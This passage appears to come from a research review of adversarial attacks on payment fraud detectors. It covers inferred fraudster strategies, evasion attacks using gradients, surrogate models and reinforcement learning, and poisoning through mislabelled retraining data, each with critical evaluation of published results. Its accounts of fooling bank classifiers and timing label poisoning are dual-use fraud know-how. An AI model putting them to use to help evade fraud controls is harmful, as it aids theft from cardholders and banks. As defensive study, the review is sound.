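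In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward for its choices and learns behaviour that earns more of it. Inverse reinforcement learning goes the other way. It starts with observed behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Here, each choice is the next payment: the card, device, amount, waiting time and other details. The reward is a weighted sum of features of that choice:

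r(s, a) = θ₁f₁(s, a) + θ₂f₂(s, a) + …

The state s is the payment history so far, including which payments failed, and a is the next payment. Some features describe the next payment itself, such as its amount, and others combine it with the outcome of the previous one. For example, one feature is 1 if Ant rejected the last payment as risky and the fraudster then changed the card but kept the device, and 0 otherwise. Changing cards can therefore score differently after a rejection than after a success.

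Training compares real fraudsters with simulated ones:

1. The simulated fraudster starts from the first few payments of a real sequence and chooses each later payment from 64 candidates. Of these, 48 copy a change seen between two payments in real fraud after a similar outcome. The other 16 recombine details more freely.
2. A model adapted from Ant's risk-control system predicts what happens to each simulated payment: success, rejection or another kind of failure.
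3. The system raises the weight of features that are more common in the real sequences than in the simulated ones, and lowers the others:

   θₖ ← θₖ + η(μₖ,real − μₖ,simulated − λθₖ)

Here μ is a feature's average value, η is a step size of 0.03, and λ keeps the weights small. The simulated fraudster then learns to make choices that earn more under the new weights, and the cycle repeats.

If real fraudsters switch cards after a rejection in 20% of their payments and simulated ones do so in 10%, the weight for that feature rises by about 0.003 in the next round. This makes the simulated fraudster a little more likely to switch.

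The data covered 26.28 million payments by 1.29 million users, with labelled payments from March 2025 to January 2026. In one real sequence picked out by the reward, someone rapidly retried a fixed amount on several cards, then kept trying at a lower fixed amount. A rule based on this pattern matched 35 of 885 sequences that ended in fraud (3.95%) and 4 of 1,604 that ended in a legitimate payment (0.25%). The gap was similar when the rule required a smaller or larger drop in the amount.

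The pattern is therefore about 16 times as common in fraudulent sequences as in genuine ones, but 96% of the fraudulent sequences did not contain it. Used alone, it would also produce mostly false alarms. If one in 500 such sequences ended in fraud, only about 3% of the matches would be fraudulent.

These fraudsters were probably reacting to something, since they lowered the amount after repeated failures. But the rule counts any kind of failure, so the cause could have been an empty account, a cancelled card, a fixed rule or a classifier. Someone working through a list of stolen cards would also produce the repeated failures without reacting to anything.

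#### Whether the generated frauds help detectors

He and colleagues added generated frauds equal to about 2.5% of the training set and retrained four detectors. As a control, they added the same number of repeated real frauds to measure how much of any gain comes from giving fraud more weight. The table gives the change in recall among the riskiest 2% of payments, in percentage points.

| Detector | Repeated real frauds | PaySeqGen |
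|---|---|---|
| Ant's production Transformer | +1.09 | +1.62 |
| TabFormer, another Transformer | −1.68 | −1.61 |
| GraphSAGE, a network model | +1.10 | +4.56 |
| XGBoost | +0.33 | −0.05 |

The network model improved clearly. Repeating real frauds produced about two-thirds of the gain on Ant's own detector. XGBoost did better with the repeats, perhaps because its inputs only summarise the history and leave out the order of the payments. On a small public dataset with no payment outcomes, PaySeqGen lowered recall for all four detectors.

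One comparison suggests that reactions to failed payments carry information. When the team removed from the reward the features that combine a choice with the previous outcome, the gain on Ant's detector fell from 1.62 points to 0.65, and its ROC-AUC was lower than with no generated frauds. The simulation is still incomplete. By the team's measure, only 18% of real fraud sequences had a generated one close to them, compared with 24% for a simpler program that copied past choices.

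Ant also ran a 30-day trial on live payments with two production detectors. Recall in the riskiest 2% rose from 40.7% to 43.9% for one and from 41.8% to 44.6% for the other. The system caught 393 more fraudulent payments and prevented $9,738 more in losses, or about $25 per payment. The trial compared adding PaySeqGen's frauds with adding none, rather than with repeating real ones, so it does not show how much the inferred strategies contributed.

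### Whether fraudsters imitate the cardholder

Most fraudsters apparently do not imitate the cardholder's spending, although doing so could help them evade a behavioural classifier. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) write in *FRAUD-RLA*, a paper about a laboratory attack, that most fraudsters seem uninfluenced by the cardholder's behaviour before their first fraud with a newly stolen card.

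The claim goes back to Lunghi, Paldino and colleagues (2023), who studied real card payments from the processor Worldline. They modelled the frauds on a card as a sequence and predicted each one from those before it. Artificial frauds generated this way worked about as well in training as those from standard oversampling methods. Lunghi's doctoral thesis (2025), which includes this work, describes it as the first quantitative model of fraudsters and concludes that fraudsters know little about the cards they steal.

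This favours features that compare a payment with the card's own past, since a thief who doesn't know the customer's habits can match them only by luck. But the evidence probably understates how often fraudsters imitate customers, because researchers can study only reported frauds, and cardholders are most likely to overlook a small purchase at a familiar kind of shop. A criminal who takes over a shopping account, unlike one who buys a card number, can also read the customer's purchase history.

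The finding is compatible with PaySeqGen, because a thief may know nothing about the card at the first payment and still learn from whether it goes through. Lunghi's model also predicts later frauds from earlier ones, so both groups found useful information in a fraudster's past actions.

Neither study shows fraudsters learning the limits of a particular classifier, and Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues note that research lacks proper assessments of adaptive fraudsters. A bank could test for this by using a new model on a random group of cards and the old one on the rest. If thieves were learning the new model's weaknesses, the kinds of fraud it misses should increase more in its group over the following months than ordinary drift increases them in the other. The test would be slow because of label delay, and it could miss the effect if the same criminals used cards from both groups.

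## Evasion attacks on fraud classifiers

In an evasion attack, a fraudster chooses a payment's details so that an already trained classifier accepts it. Because there is little public evidence of criminals doing this on purpose, researchers have occasionally simulated these attacks. Lunghi, Simitsis and Bontempi (2026) write that research on such attacks has largely ignored card fraud, and that it is unclear how well attacks developed for image recognition work against security systems. Published success rates vary from about 10% to 100%, mainly because studies differ in what they allow the attacker to know and change.

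### What the fraudster controls, knows and cannot see

In *FRAUD-RLA*, the laboratory attack mentioned earlier, Lunghi and colleagues split a payment's features into three groups:

x = (x_c, x_k, x_u)

The fraudster sets x_c, knows x_k but cannot change it, and cannot see x_u. For a thief who orders the €180 headphones with a stolen card number, the groups might look like this:

| Group | Examples |
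|---|---|
| Attacker-controlled | Amount, time, merchant, delivery address, and to some extent the device and IP address |
| Known but fixed | Card brand, issuing bank, expiry date |
| Hidden | The card's 30-day mean, its earlier payments today, the merchant's past fraud rate |

How much of a customer's history a thief can see depends on the type of fraud. Someone who has taken over a shopping account can read its order history, and malware on a customer's computer can expose the list of transactions in their online bank. The thief's own payments also add to the hidden payment counts, so after making five payments in an hour, the thief knows the count for that hour is at least five.

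Evasion also depends on how much the attacker knows about the classifier. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, while a black-box attacker knows at most its decisions. Security researchers often assume the white-box case because they expect secrets to leak. For card fraud, Lunghi and colleagues instead assume that a fraudster may know roughly how a bank builds its features, but not the trained model's parameters, which change with each retraining, or the history of each stolen card. A skilled criminal could obtain some of this information, but probably not for thousands of cards.

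### Why attacks on images do not carry over

Image attacks are the best-known kind. Shifting every pixel of a panda photograph by an amount too small to notice can make a classifier label it a gibbon. The simplest method calculates the gradient, which shows how the classifier's error changes as each input changes, and moves every input a small step in the direction that increases the error:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇J)

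Here J is the error and ε is the size of the step. The same calculation works on a table of payments, but the thief may be unable to make the change it gives. In the earlier logistic regression example, the thief's €420 payment scored 45%, partly because the card had four other payments in the last hour. Reducing that count to one would cut the score to about 5%, but the thief cannot take back three payments.

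Aggregated features also have to agree with one another. A gradient method can return a payment preceded by three others in the last hour but only two in the last 24 hours, which is impossible. The system in Carminati, Santini and colleagues' *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2020) accepts only raw transactions and computes the aggregates itself. An attacker therefore has to find a transaction that produces the desired aggregates, and such a transaction may not exist.

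A card thief also risks losing a card with each test, because the test is itself a payment and a decline may get the card blocked. An attacker on an image classifier, by contrast, can submit many trial pictures before using the finished one. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) compares the thief's situation with research on attackers who face a stream of opportunities and cannot undo a choice. The thief has to divide a limited stock of cards between learning and stealing. As an invented example, suppose a thief has 100 cards, 30% of untested payments succeed, and 20 cards are enough to find a pattern that works 60% of the time. Learning first gives 54 successes instead of 30. If finding the pattern took 80 cards, the total would be 36, a gain of only six.

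In attacks on image classifiers, the altered image must still look like the original because a person may see it. Fraud investigators look at only a few payments a day, the ones that already seem suspicious, so Lunghi and colleagues argue that a fraudulent payment need not look natural or resemble any particular original. This argument fits card issuers fairly well, but online merchants less so, because they screen a sizeable share of their orders by hand.

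In a doctoral thesis, Lunghi (2025) tested some of the most common attacks from the wider literature and found that they perform poorly in card fraud because their designers assumed a different kind of attacker.

### Gradient attacks on scrambled card data

Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, applied the gradient method above to the European card dataset. They trained a logistic regression that caught 92% of the test frauds. When they used full access to the model to alter the frauds it had caught, recall fell to 56%.

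The attack changed all 30 columns, 28 of which are scrambled sums that no fraudster can set. In the paper's printed example, the amount went from €19.73 to €17.53 and the time moved by about two seconds, so nearly all the effect came from the scrambled columns. Each change to those columns was larger than the standard deviation of any of the 28.

Recall stopped falling at 56% however large the changes became. A probable cause is rounding. When the model scores a fraud at almost exactly 1, the computed gradient can round to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. Fok and colleagues suggest instead that extreme values may make frauds unrealistic and easier to detect, but that is unlikely with logistic regression, where moving further in the right direction always lowers the score.

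The team then gave 36 examples that had fooled the logistic regression to a random forest that had played no part in creating them, and 34 fooled it too. The paper reports this as a 94% success rate, but the logistic regression had caught about 90 frauds before the attack, so only about 38% of the attacked frauds got past both models. The forest's scores before the attack are also suspiciously high. It had 95% recall with perfect precision, an F1 score of 0.97, while Musayev's carefully tested forest reached 0.86 on the same dataset. Data leakage could explain the difference, and a model that has memorised its test frauds may behave unpredictably when they change.

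Carminati and colleagues tried three gradient methods on bank transfers and found that the attacks carried over between models much less well. Two of the methods fooled a neural network with more than 98% of the altered frauds, but only 16% of those frauds also fooled a random forest trained on the same data and features. The third fooled the network 12% of the time and the forest 9%. Even these rates require an insider who can write aggregated values directly into the bank's system.

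### Loan applications and one production system

Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, tried to produce altered records that could really occur. They adapted three image attacks that need only a model's outputs and tested them on 1,000 German loan applications, using the 300 risky ones as a stand-in for fraud. An XGBoost model correctly flagged 82 of the risky applications in the test set, and they used the attacks to try to get these accepted.

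The unmodified attacks never succeeded. They stopped as soon as the fraud score dropped below 0.5, while the model rejected anything above a much lower threshold, as fraud systems usually do. Once the attacks used the right threshold, all three succeeded every time, but up to 87% of the values they produced were unrealistic. Cartella and colleagues then added three restrictions:

- Every value had to be of a possible type, such as a whole number for a count.
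- The attack could not change four fields, including age and credit history.
- Changing a field that a human reviewer would probably check counted as a larger change, so the attack avoided it.

The success rate stayed at 100%. For one attack, the last restriction cut changes to commonly checked fields from 592 to 214.

The perfect score reflects assumptions that favour the attacker. In one example, the attack got an application accepted by changing only the status of the applicant's checking account, which a lender would probably verify. The attacks could also query the model without limit. The paper reports similar results on the IEEE-CIS online payments but gives no figures.

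A separate test is more informative because it used a production system, though the paper does not disclose the system's purpose or owner. The team trained a surrogate model to imitate the real detector and used it to alter 44 fraudulent transactions. The production system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than before, and it automatically accepted six of the 44 (13.6%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 27%. The observed rate is far below the 100% from the laboratory, and no other study here submitted altered transactions to a live system.

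### Imitating one bank customer

In *Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System*, Carminati, Polino and colleagues (2018) attacked Banksealer, a system for ranking suspicious bank transfers that they had developed and tested on data from a large Italian bank. Banksealer learns each customer's habits from past transfers, without any examples of fraud, and scores new transfers by how unusual they are and how much money they involve. Analysts then check the highest-ranked transfers.

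Carminati and colleagues imagine an attacker who has infected a customer's computer with malware, watched the customer's transfers and built a copy of their Banksealer profile. The fraudulent transfers come from the customer's own connection and the money goes to an accomplice's account, so the attacker can choose only amounts and times. They treat the theft as an optimisation problem in which the attacker maximises the amount stolen while keeping each transfer's predicted risk low and the customer's totals within their usual range.

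The transfers were real, but the bank had no recorded fraud, so the team simulated all the frauds. Among customers with enough history, Banksealer placed 81% of a mixture of ordinary simulated frauds in the riskiest 1% of transfers, but only about 20% of the imitation frauds. Analysts would have had to check the riskiest 5%, about 3,000 transfers, to find all the imitation frauds. When the team included customers with little history, analysts would have had to check the riskiest 11%, or about 8,000.

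This concealment reduces how much the attacker can steal. These figures come from tests with about 100 imitation frauds, which steal roughly a hundredth of what the attacker would get by sending every fraud the method generated. Carminati and colleagues also note that the attacker needs the customer's whole history and good estimates of Banksealer's settings, and that they knew of no malware this complex.

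### Training a surrogate model on old bank data

The 2020 paper by Carminati and colleagues relaxes some of these demands. The attacker has an old set of transfers from the same bank and one month of each victim's history, 18 transfers on average. They train a random forest on the old data as a surrogate, propose transfers from the victim's account, discard any that the surrogate flags, and send the rest.

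Again, the customers' transfers were real and the frauds were simulated. Bank experts helped design the frauds used to train the detectors. The researchers then attacked six detectors, each of which flagged the riskiest 1% of transfers. They tried three strategies, from 20 transfers of €2,500 per victim to five of €15,000. The table gives the range of results across the three strategies for an attacker who knew nothing about the detector.

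| Detector | Ordinary simulated frauds missed | Attack transfers missed | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 4% | 60–63% | 68–93% |
| XGBoost | 6% | 80–87% | 26–69% |
| Model that learns from analysts' feedback | 10% | 54–84% | 36–100% |
| Neural network | 13% | 85–89% | 22–44% |
| Logistic regression | 54% | 98–100% | 0–5% |
| Banksealer | 89% | 75–95% | 6–26% |

Carminati and colleagues summarise the evasion rate as 60% to 100%, though it was as low as 45% in one test. The second column shows how much of this evasion was due to the attack. Banksealer already missed 89% of ordinary simulated frauds, so the attack made little difference to it. The bank's analysts, who mainly distrusted transfers from abroad, chose its settings, whereas the team tuned the other models on the simulated frauds. The attack had a much larger effect on the random forest, which went from missing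 4% to missing about 62%.

In the last column, an attack means all the transfers sent from one victim's account. If each transfer has a 62% chance of passing, three or four will all pass only about one time in five. In the tests, the random forest detected at least 68% of attacks. An alert can lead the bank to freeze the account, and Carminati and colleagues consider the risk of being caught a serious deterrent.

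Extra knowledge helped the attacker surprisingly little. The random forest missed 57% to 59% of the transfers when the attacker had the bank's training data, and 52% to 65% when the attacker knew how the bank built its features. With complete knowledge, the attacker's surrogate was an exact copy of the detector, so every transfer the attacker sent got through. But the surrogate rejected more than 60% of the transfers the attacker wanted to send past the random forest.

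All the data came from one bank, so the study does not show whether a surrogate trained on another bank's customers would work. The detectors had learned only the kinds of fraud the experts simulated. A bank with years of varied real fraud and regular retraining might do better, as the paper acknowledges. The sums are also far larger than those in typical card fraud.

### Choosing customers who are easy to defraud

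Some customers are easier to imitate than others. In *FRAUDability*, Doytshman, Momiyama and colleagues (2023) studied purchases made on an e-commerce platform between 2010 and 2012, which resemble card payments more than bank transfers do. They assume an attacker who has taken over many shopping accounts and can read their purchase histories. A model trained on some of these accounts predicts how much the attacker could steal from each new account without detection, and the attacker concentrates on the 100 accounts with the highest predictions.

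The purchases were real and the frauds were inserted by the team. The main target was a detector that looks for unusual purchases without using fraud labels. The table shows the share of inserted frauds that escaped detection when the attacker had data on 1,921 customers:

| How the attacker chose the purchase | Random customers | Customers predicted to be vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 24% | 38% |
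| With an amount predicted from past purchases | 36% | 58% |
| With a gradient method designed to delay detection | 93% | 98% |

Targeting vulnerable customers helped attackers most when the fraud was crude. When attackers made random purchases, targeting raised the average amount stolen per customer from €215 to €574. The vulnerable customers tended to have irregular spending, which probably made the detector less likely to flag a new purchase as unusual.

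The 93% and 98% figures are less reliable. The paper says in one place that the attacked detector classified the inserted purchases, but its formula for success uses the attacker's surrogate, the model that the gradient method is designed to fool. The test also included only customers with at least 30 purchases, about 1% of the total. Finally, the isolation forest's poor results on Alipay's transfers suggest that detectors trained without fraud labels are a weak stand-in for supervised ones.

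### Learning from accepted and declined payments

*FRAUD-RLA* comes closest to the situation of an ordinary card thief, who has no training data or purchase history. It uses reinforcement learning to train a program that, at each attempt, receives the known features of a card and chooses values for the features it controls. The reward is 1 if the detector accepts the payment and 0 otherwise. Choices that earn rewards become more likely, while the program keeps some randomness so that it can find better ones.

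Lunghi and colleagues first tested *FRAUD-RLA* on payments from the Université Libre de Bruxelles generator. The detector combined a random forest or a neural network with a rule that rejected extreme values. They compared the attack with an imitation attack that copies typical values from 1,000 or more past payments, data that *FRAUD-RLA* does not need. The table gives the percentage of attempts that the detector accepted, averaged over all attempts so far.

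| Hidden from the attacker | Forest, first 300 attempts | Forest, all 4,000 | Forest, imitation | Network, first 300 attempts | Network, all 4,000 | Network, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the attacker sets every feature | 15% | 75% | 86% | 72% | 89% | 90% |
| Merchant history | 12% | 53% | 57% | 64% | 91% | 60% |
| Card history | 32% | 74% | 66% | 79% | 92% | 75% |
| Both | 24% | 28% | 26% | 80% | 97% | 33% |

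The last row shows the realistic case. The attack's success rate averaged 97% over 4,000 attempts against the neural network and 28% against the random forest. Before the attack, the two models missed almost the same share of ordinary frauds, 19% for the network and 18% for the forest. The attack therefore gained about ten percentage points against the forest, and nearly all its successes there were frauds of a kind the forest often missed anyway.

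Imitating normal payments worked only 33% of the time against the network in that row, so *FRAUD-RLA* must have found values that the network accepted even though they were unlike typical payments. This supports the argument that a payment does not need to look natural. Oddly, the attack did better against the network with both histories hidden than with full control, perhaps because it had fewer values to choose and so less to learn.

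The number of cards lost reflects the attacker's expense better than the percentages do. If every decline makes a card unusable, the attacker would lose about 60 cards in the first 300 attempts against the network and about 120 over all 4,000. Against the forest, the attacker would lose about 2,900.

Several simplifications favour the attacker. The program earns the same reward for a €1 payment as for a €400 one, so it could score perfectly by finding tiny amounts that the detector always accepts. The detector never retrains. Each attempt also has no effect on the next, whereas 4,000 real attempts would raise the counts for the devices and merchants involved.

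Another simplification, balancing the data so that half the payments were fraud, makes the attack harder than it would be in practice. The forest's precision of 95% on such data implies that it flagged about 4% of genuine payments. At a real fraud rate of 0.2%, that would mean about 26 false alerts for every fraud caught. A bank with limited investigators would have to flag far fewer payments, so it would miss more fraud even without an attack.

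Lunghi and colleagues repeated the test on the European card set, where attacks on the forest succeeded much more often, between 64% and 91% of the time depending on how many columns the attacker controlled. These data are real, but the team had to choose at random which scrambled columns were controlled, known or hidden, so the experiment does not match anything a thief could do. The result on simulated data is more useful here because those features have known meanings.

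### What transfers to live card systems

None of these studies shows how often an evasion attack would succeed against a bank's live card system. The nearest figure is Cartella and colleagues' 13.6%, but the system they tested may not handle card payments. The 94% to 100% rates do not transfer to a live card system because they come from changing columns a fraudster cannot set, from detectors the attacker has copied, or from models the attacker can query freely.

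Hiding card and merchant history from attackers probably makes evasion harder. In the *FRAUD-RLA* simulation, it cut the success rate of imitation attacks from 86% to 26% against the random forest and from 90% to 33% against the neural network. A thief who has only a card number can't see this history either. This gives banks a further reason to use features that compare a payment with the card's past, which also help detect ordinary fraud.

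A customer's transaction history offers much less protection when the criminal can read it, as after an account takeover or malware infection. The Italian results are more relevant to those cases, even though they concern transfers.

Random forests resisted attack better than neural networks in both the Italian study and *FRAUD-RLA*. The two teams used different data and attacks, so this is reasonably good evidence, although the networks were small and simple. None of these studies attacked a payment foundation model. Such models are worth testing because they are neural networks, but they also rely heavily on long histories that a thief cannot see.

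Live systems also give attackers poorer feedback than *FRAUD-RLA* assumes. In the issuer system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, the classifier scored payments only after approval, so a thief could learn nothing about the score from an accepted payment. The thief would learn of a high score only later, when the card stopped working. A decline is also ambiguous, because it may have nothing to do with the classifier. Some risky payments lead to step-up authentication instead of a decline, and a thief who cannot pass that check gains nothing from a lower score that still triggers it.

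A bank that retrains its classifier every day on investigators' findings may close a gap that a thief has used dozens of cards to find, but Lunghi and colleagues think a fast attack could be over before the classifier adapts. Retraining may even help the thief if the successful frauds were small and no cardholder complained, because the bank will then add them to its training data as genuine payments.

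## Poisoning attacks through retraining

A classifier becomes less accurate as behaviour changes unless it is retrained, but retraining can reinforce its mistakes. If a fraud goes undetected and nobody disputes it, the bank adds it to the next training set as a genuine payment, and the classifier learns to treat similar payments as genuine. A fraudster who causes this deliberately is carrying out a poisoning attack. The fraudster needs no access to the bank's data, because the bank applies the wrong label itself.

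### How a wrong label moves the boundary

Suppose that 20 of the last 100 payments of one type were fraud, and that the bank blocks any payment scoring above 25%. The classifier scores this type at about 20%, so the bank lets the payments through. A fraudster then makes 100 more payments of this type, and no victim complains.

| Training data for this type of payment | Frauds | Genuine | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
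| Before the attack | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| After it, with the bank's labels | 20 | 180 | 10% |
| After it, with correct labels | 120 | 80 | 60% |

With correct labels, the bank would have started blocking these payments. Instead the score has halved, so the fraudster has room to try something slightly riskier, such as a larger amount.

Accepted frauds also enter the customer's history immediately and change the averages and counts behind the aggregated features, so the next fraud looks more normal even if the model has not been retrained. In experiments, this effect is hard to separate from the effect of the wrong labels.

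### A simulated attack on bank transfers

The fullest test is *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023), which used transfers from an Italian bank. One dataset had 588,211 transfers from December 2012 to September 2013, and the other had 475,767 from October 2014 to February 2015. The legitimate transfers were real, but nearly all the frauds were simulated with a procedure that banking experts had checked.

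The hypothetical attacker has malware on 30 customers' devices and can see their past transfers and send new ones. In each round, the attacker generates transfers that fit the victim's habits and, as in Carminati and colleagues' 2020 attack, sends only those that pass a surrogate of the bank's detector. After the bank retrains its detector, the attacker tries to steal more money. If the detector flags a transfer, the bank freezes the account and the attacker loses that victim.

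Paladini and colleagues ran this for eight weeks against six detectors, which retrained every week or every two weeks. The attacker followed a cautious, medium or greedy strategy and had one of three levels of knowledge:

- **Full knowledge:** an exact copy of the detector.
- **Partial knowledge:** the detector's features and its retraining schedule, but not its algorithm or training data.
- **No knowledge:** nothing about the detector. The attacker still had some of the victims' past transfers and, as with partial knowledge, the older dataset for training a surrogate.

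The table gives the range across the three strategies with retraining every two weeks. Each result is an average of three runs.

| Detector | Stolen, no knowledge | Victims protected, no knowledge | Stolen, full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | €42,000–65,000 | 87–91% | €265,000–347,000 |
| Active learning (random forest plus a neural network) | €47,000–63,000 | 83–88% | €213,000–328,000 |
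| XGBoost | €147,000–265,000 | 71–72% | €363,000–468,000 |
| Logistic regression | €231,000–300,000 | 58–70% | €362,000–871,000 |
| Neural network | €218,000–309,000 | 54–62% | €461,000–555,000 |
| Support vector machine | €187,000–350,000 | 57–67% | €836,000–1,029,000 |

With full knowledge, the attacker took up to €1.03 million and, as in the evasion tests, no detector flagged a transfer. With partial or no knowledge, the detectors protected between 53% and 91% of victims, and average losses ranged from about €42,000 to €388,000. A victim counts as protected if the detector eventually flagged a fraud on the account, so some of these victims had already lost money. Partial knowledge gave the attacker no consistent advantage over no knowledge.

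The random forest and the active learning model lost the least, which fits the evasion results. But in tests before the attack, they also flagged more genuine transfers (7% and 9%) than the other four detectors (4% to 5%). Some of their resistance may come from flagging more transfers overall.

All six detectors raised far more alarms than investigators at most banks could handle. A bank that flagged only the riskiest 1% of transfers would probably protect fewer victims.

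#### How much of the loss came from retraining

Paladini and colleagues did not run the same attack against detectors that never retrained, so their results do not separate poisoning from ordinary evasion. The amount stolen grew by 21% to 128% a week when the attacker had limited knowledge. But the strategies were designed to raise the amounts over time, and each accepted fraud also shifted the victim's own averages, so some of this growth could have occurred without retraining.

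The indirect evidence is mixed. Weekly and two-weekly retraining gave similar results in most tests, although retraining more often should have changed the losses if wrong labels were driving them. The main exception was the neural network under a fully informed attacker, who stole between €729,000 and €914,000 with weekly retraining and at most €555,000 with two-weekly retraining.

The accepted frauds were also few. When the attacker had limited knowledge, they made up about 0.01% to 0.02% of all transfers, or roughly 55 to 115 in total. The detectors gave recent transfers only moderately more weight, counting a new transfer about twice as much as one from four months earlier. So few examples are unlikely to change a model's general behaviour, although they could matter for the rare kinds of transfer they resemble.

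Ventura's master's thesis from the same university, *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, reports larger losses. Ventura attacked eight detectors through 15 victims, using several surrogate models together. With full knowledge and a cautious strategy, the attacker took between about €975,000 and more than €2.5 million through transfers within Italy, but only €70,000 to €175,000 through transfers abroad. The domestic figures average at least €65,000 per victim over eight weeks, a loss most customers would notice.

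### Training on artificial frauds

Paladini and colleagues also tested a countermeasure. Each time the bank retrains its model, it takes random genuine transfers, keeps their amounts and times, and replaces details such as the recipient and the internet connection. The altered transfers resemble those of a criminal who imitates the customer's spending but has to send the money elsewhere. The bank selects the ones its current model wrongly accepts, labels them as fraud and trains the model again.

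| Detector | Change in losses, attacker with partial or no knowledge | Change in losses, attacker with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | −98% to −100% | −69% to −81% |
| Random forest | −72% to −100% | −64% to −76% |
| Support vector machine | −68% to −99.5% | −63% to −84% |
| Logistic regression | −48% to −88% | −19% to −71% |
| Neural network | −45% to −92% | −18% to −59% |
| Active learning | +32% to −71% | −20% to −27% |

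In the paper's introduction, the cuts under limited knowledge range from 31.89% to 95.55% where the attack was not stopped outright. But in its detailed results, the 31.89% is an increase, for the active learning model against a cautious attacker with no knowledge. The smallest cut for the other five detectors was about 45%.

The countermeasure raised false positives by 13% to 83%, depending on the detector. A detector that had flagged 500 of every 10,000 genuine transfers would now flag about 570 to 910. Paladini and colleagues did not subtract the cost of these extra alarms from the money saved.

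Most of the benefit came from stopping the first fraud on an account. Once a fraud had got through, the detector still performed poorly on later ones, and in some tests the weekly growth in thefts was higher than before. The countermeasure therefore protects against evasion more than against poisoning. The results may also be somewhat optimistic, because the team chose the number of artificial frauds for each detector using examples from its own attack, and a criminal with a different method might be more successful.

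Two existing defences, one that removes unusual training examples and one borrowed from image recognition, brought no consistent benefit. Removing unusual examples fails here because the attacker designs the transfers to look ordinary.

### How far this reaches card payments

In the simulation, victims never report fraud. The bank learns of a fraud only if the detector flags it, so a wrong label stays wrong for the full eight weeks. In practice, cardholders can dispute a payment, which corrects the label, and the issuer normally cancels the card.

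The accepted fraudulent transfers averaged roughly €500 to €3,900 when the attacker had limited knowledge, far more than the €76 average for fraudulent card payments in the European Economic Area in 2024. A card thief could keep payments small enough to go unnoticed, but would then earn little from each. Raising the amounts step by step also requires weeks of control over the same account, which is more plausible after an account takeover than with a stolen card number.

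Lunghi and colleagues argued in 2023 that even many fraudsters working together would struggle to affect a card classifier, because it trains on so many payments. The European processor described earlier had about 2.5 million payments in its 16-day training window. If 100 of them were frauds labelled as genuine, only about one in five trees in its random forest would train on any of the 100, because each tree uses only about one in 500 genuine payments. The separate forest trained on investigators' findings would be safer still, since an undetected fraud on an unchecked card never enters its training data.

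Lunghi and colleagues note that banks often give recent payments more influence when they retrain to keep up with drift, which reduces the number of payments an attacker needs to poison the model.

#### How long a wrong label lasts

The attacker's window depends on how soon the bank assumes an undisputed payment is genuine, how long the cardholder takes to dispute a fraud, and how often the bank retrains. Suppose a cardholder disputes a fraud 40 days after it happened, and the bank corrects the label the next time it retrains. The table counts days from the fraud, which is also the day the retraining schedule starts.

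| Wait before a payment counts as genuine | Retraining | Wrong label enters training | Label corrected | Models trained on the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | Daily | Day 7 | Day 40 | 33 |
| 7 days | Weekly | Day 7 | Day 42 | 5 |
| 7 days | Every 30 days | Day 30 | Day 60 | 1 |
| 30 days | Weekly | Day 35 | Day 42 | 1 |
| 45 days | Any | Never | – | 0 |

On average, the error lasts for the time to the dispute minus the waiting time, which is 33 days in the first three rows. The retraining interval determines how many successive models the attacker can build on. An attacker who raises the amounts after each retraining gets five steps with weekly retraining but only one with monthly retraining.

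A longer wait shortens the window but makes the training data older. Moving from 7 to 45 days would make the newest genuine payments 38 days older, though the bank can still use confirmed frauds immediately. No practical wait removes every wrong label, because some frauds are disputed even later and others never are. These wrong labels stay in the data until the training window moves past them.

Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, writes that payment systems commonly observe payments for 120 days or more before evaluating a fraud model. Poisoning is hard to spot in the meantime. In Solozobov's tests on the IEEE-CIS online payment data, monitoring without labels caught every simulated change in the features but missed changes in fraud risk when the features stayed the same. An attacker who imitates ordinary payments would try to change the fraud risk without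 changing the features.

### Poisoning studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly assume an attacker with powers that a card thief lacks. In *A Comparative Analysis of Backdoor and Label-Flipping Attacks*, Fashoto, Olamijuwon and colleagues (2025) poisoned 5% of the fraudulent and 15% of the genuine training data from the European card dataset. AdaBoost performed worst, with a PR-AUC of 0.62 when they chose strategically which labels to change. A random forest reached 0.89 under a backdoor attack, which teaches a model to misclassify payments that carry a particular marker.

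Both the scale of the attack and the scores are doubtful guides to real attacks. Fifteen percent of the genuine payments in that dataset is about 43,000, or 87 times the number of real frauds. The forest scored 0.89 under attack, higher than the 0.847 that Musayev's carefully tested forest reached without an attack, so something in the test, possibly SMOTE, may have inflated the scores.

The survey *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026) reports that randomly changing 5% of labels in insurance claims data cut fraud recall from 88% to 47%. Undetected fraud has a different effect on labels, because it only adds frauds marked as genuine. Among 100,000 payments with 200 frauds, changing 5% of labels at random would mark about 4,990 genuine payments as fraud and only 10 frauds as genuine.

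Federated learning creates another risk. Each bank trains a shared model on its own payments and sends only the model updates to a central server, so a dishonest or compromised bank could send harmful ones. Panth and Nigam (2026), in *Scalable and Verifiable Federated Learning for Cross-Institution Financial Fraud Detection*, designed a check that detects inconsistent updates, but they state that it cannot recognise a consistent update with malicious content. They tested the system on the European card set, divided among ten simulated banks.

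With some newer models, poisoning could take effect without retraining. Tabular foundation models read a set of labelled examples each time they make a prediction, so a mislabelled example can affect decisions as soon as it enters that set. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, tested two such models on network intrusion data. When 10 of the 2,000 examples carried an artificial marker and a false "harmless" label, one model accepted 96% of attacks with the same marker and the other accepted 99.7%.

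Relabelling real attacks as harmless, which is closer to what happens when fraud goes undetected, did much less damage. With 10% of the labels corrupted, both models still classified more than 99% of cases correctly. At 20%, one stayed at 99% and the other fell to 88%. Choosing only real, correctly labelled examples close to the opposite class caused no systematic harm. The datasets were balanced and the models were almost perfect on them before poisoning, so the same errors could do more damage in payments, where fraud is rare and harder to recognise.

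## Robustness tests and defences

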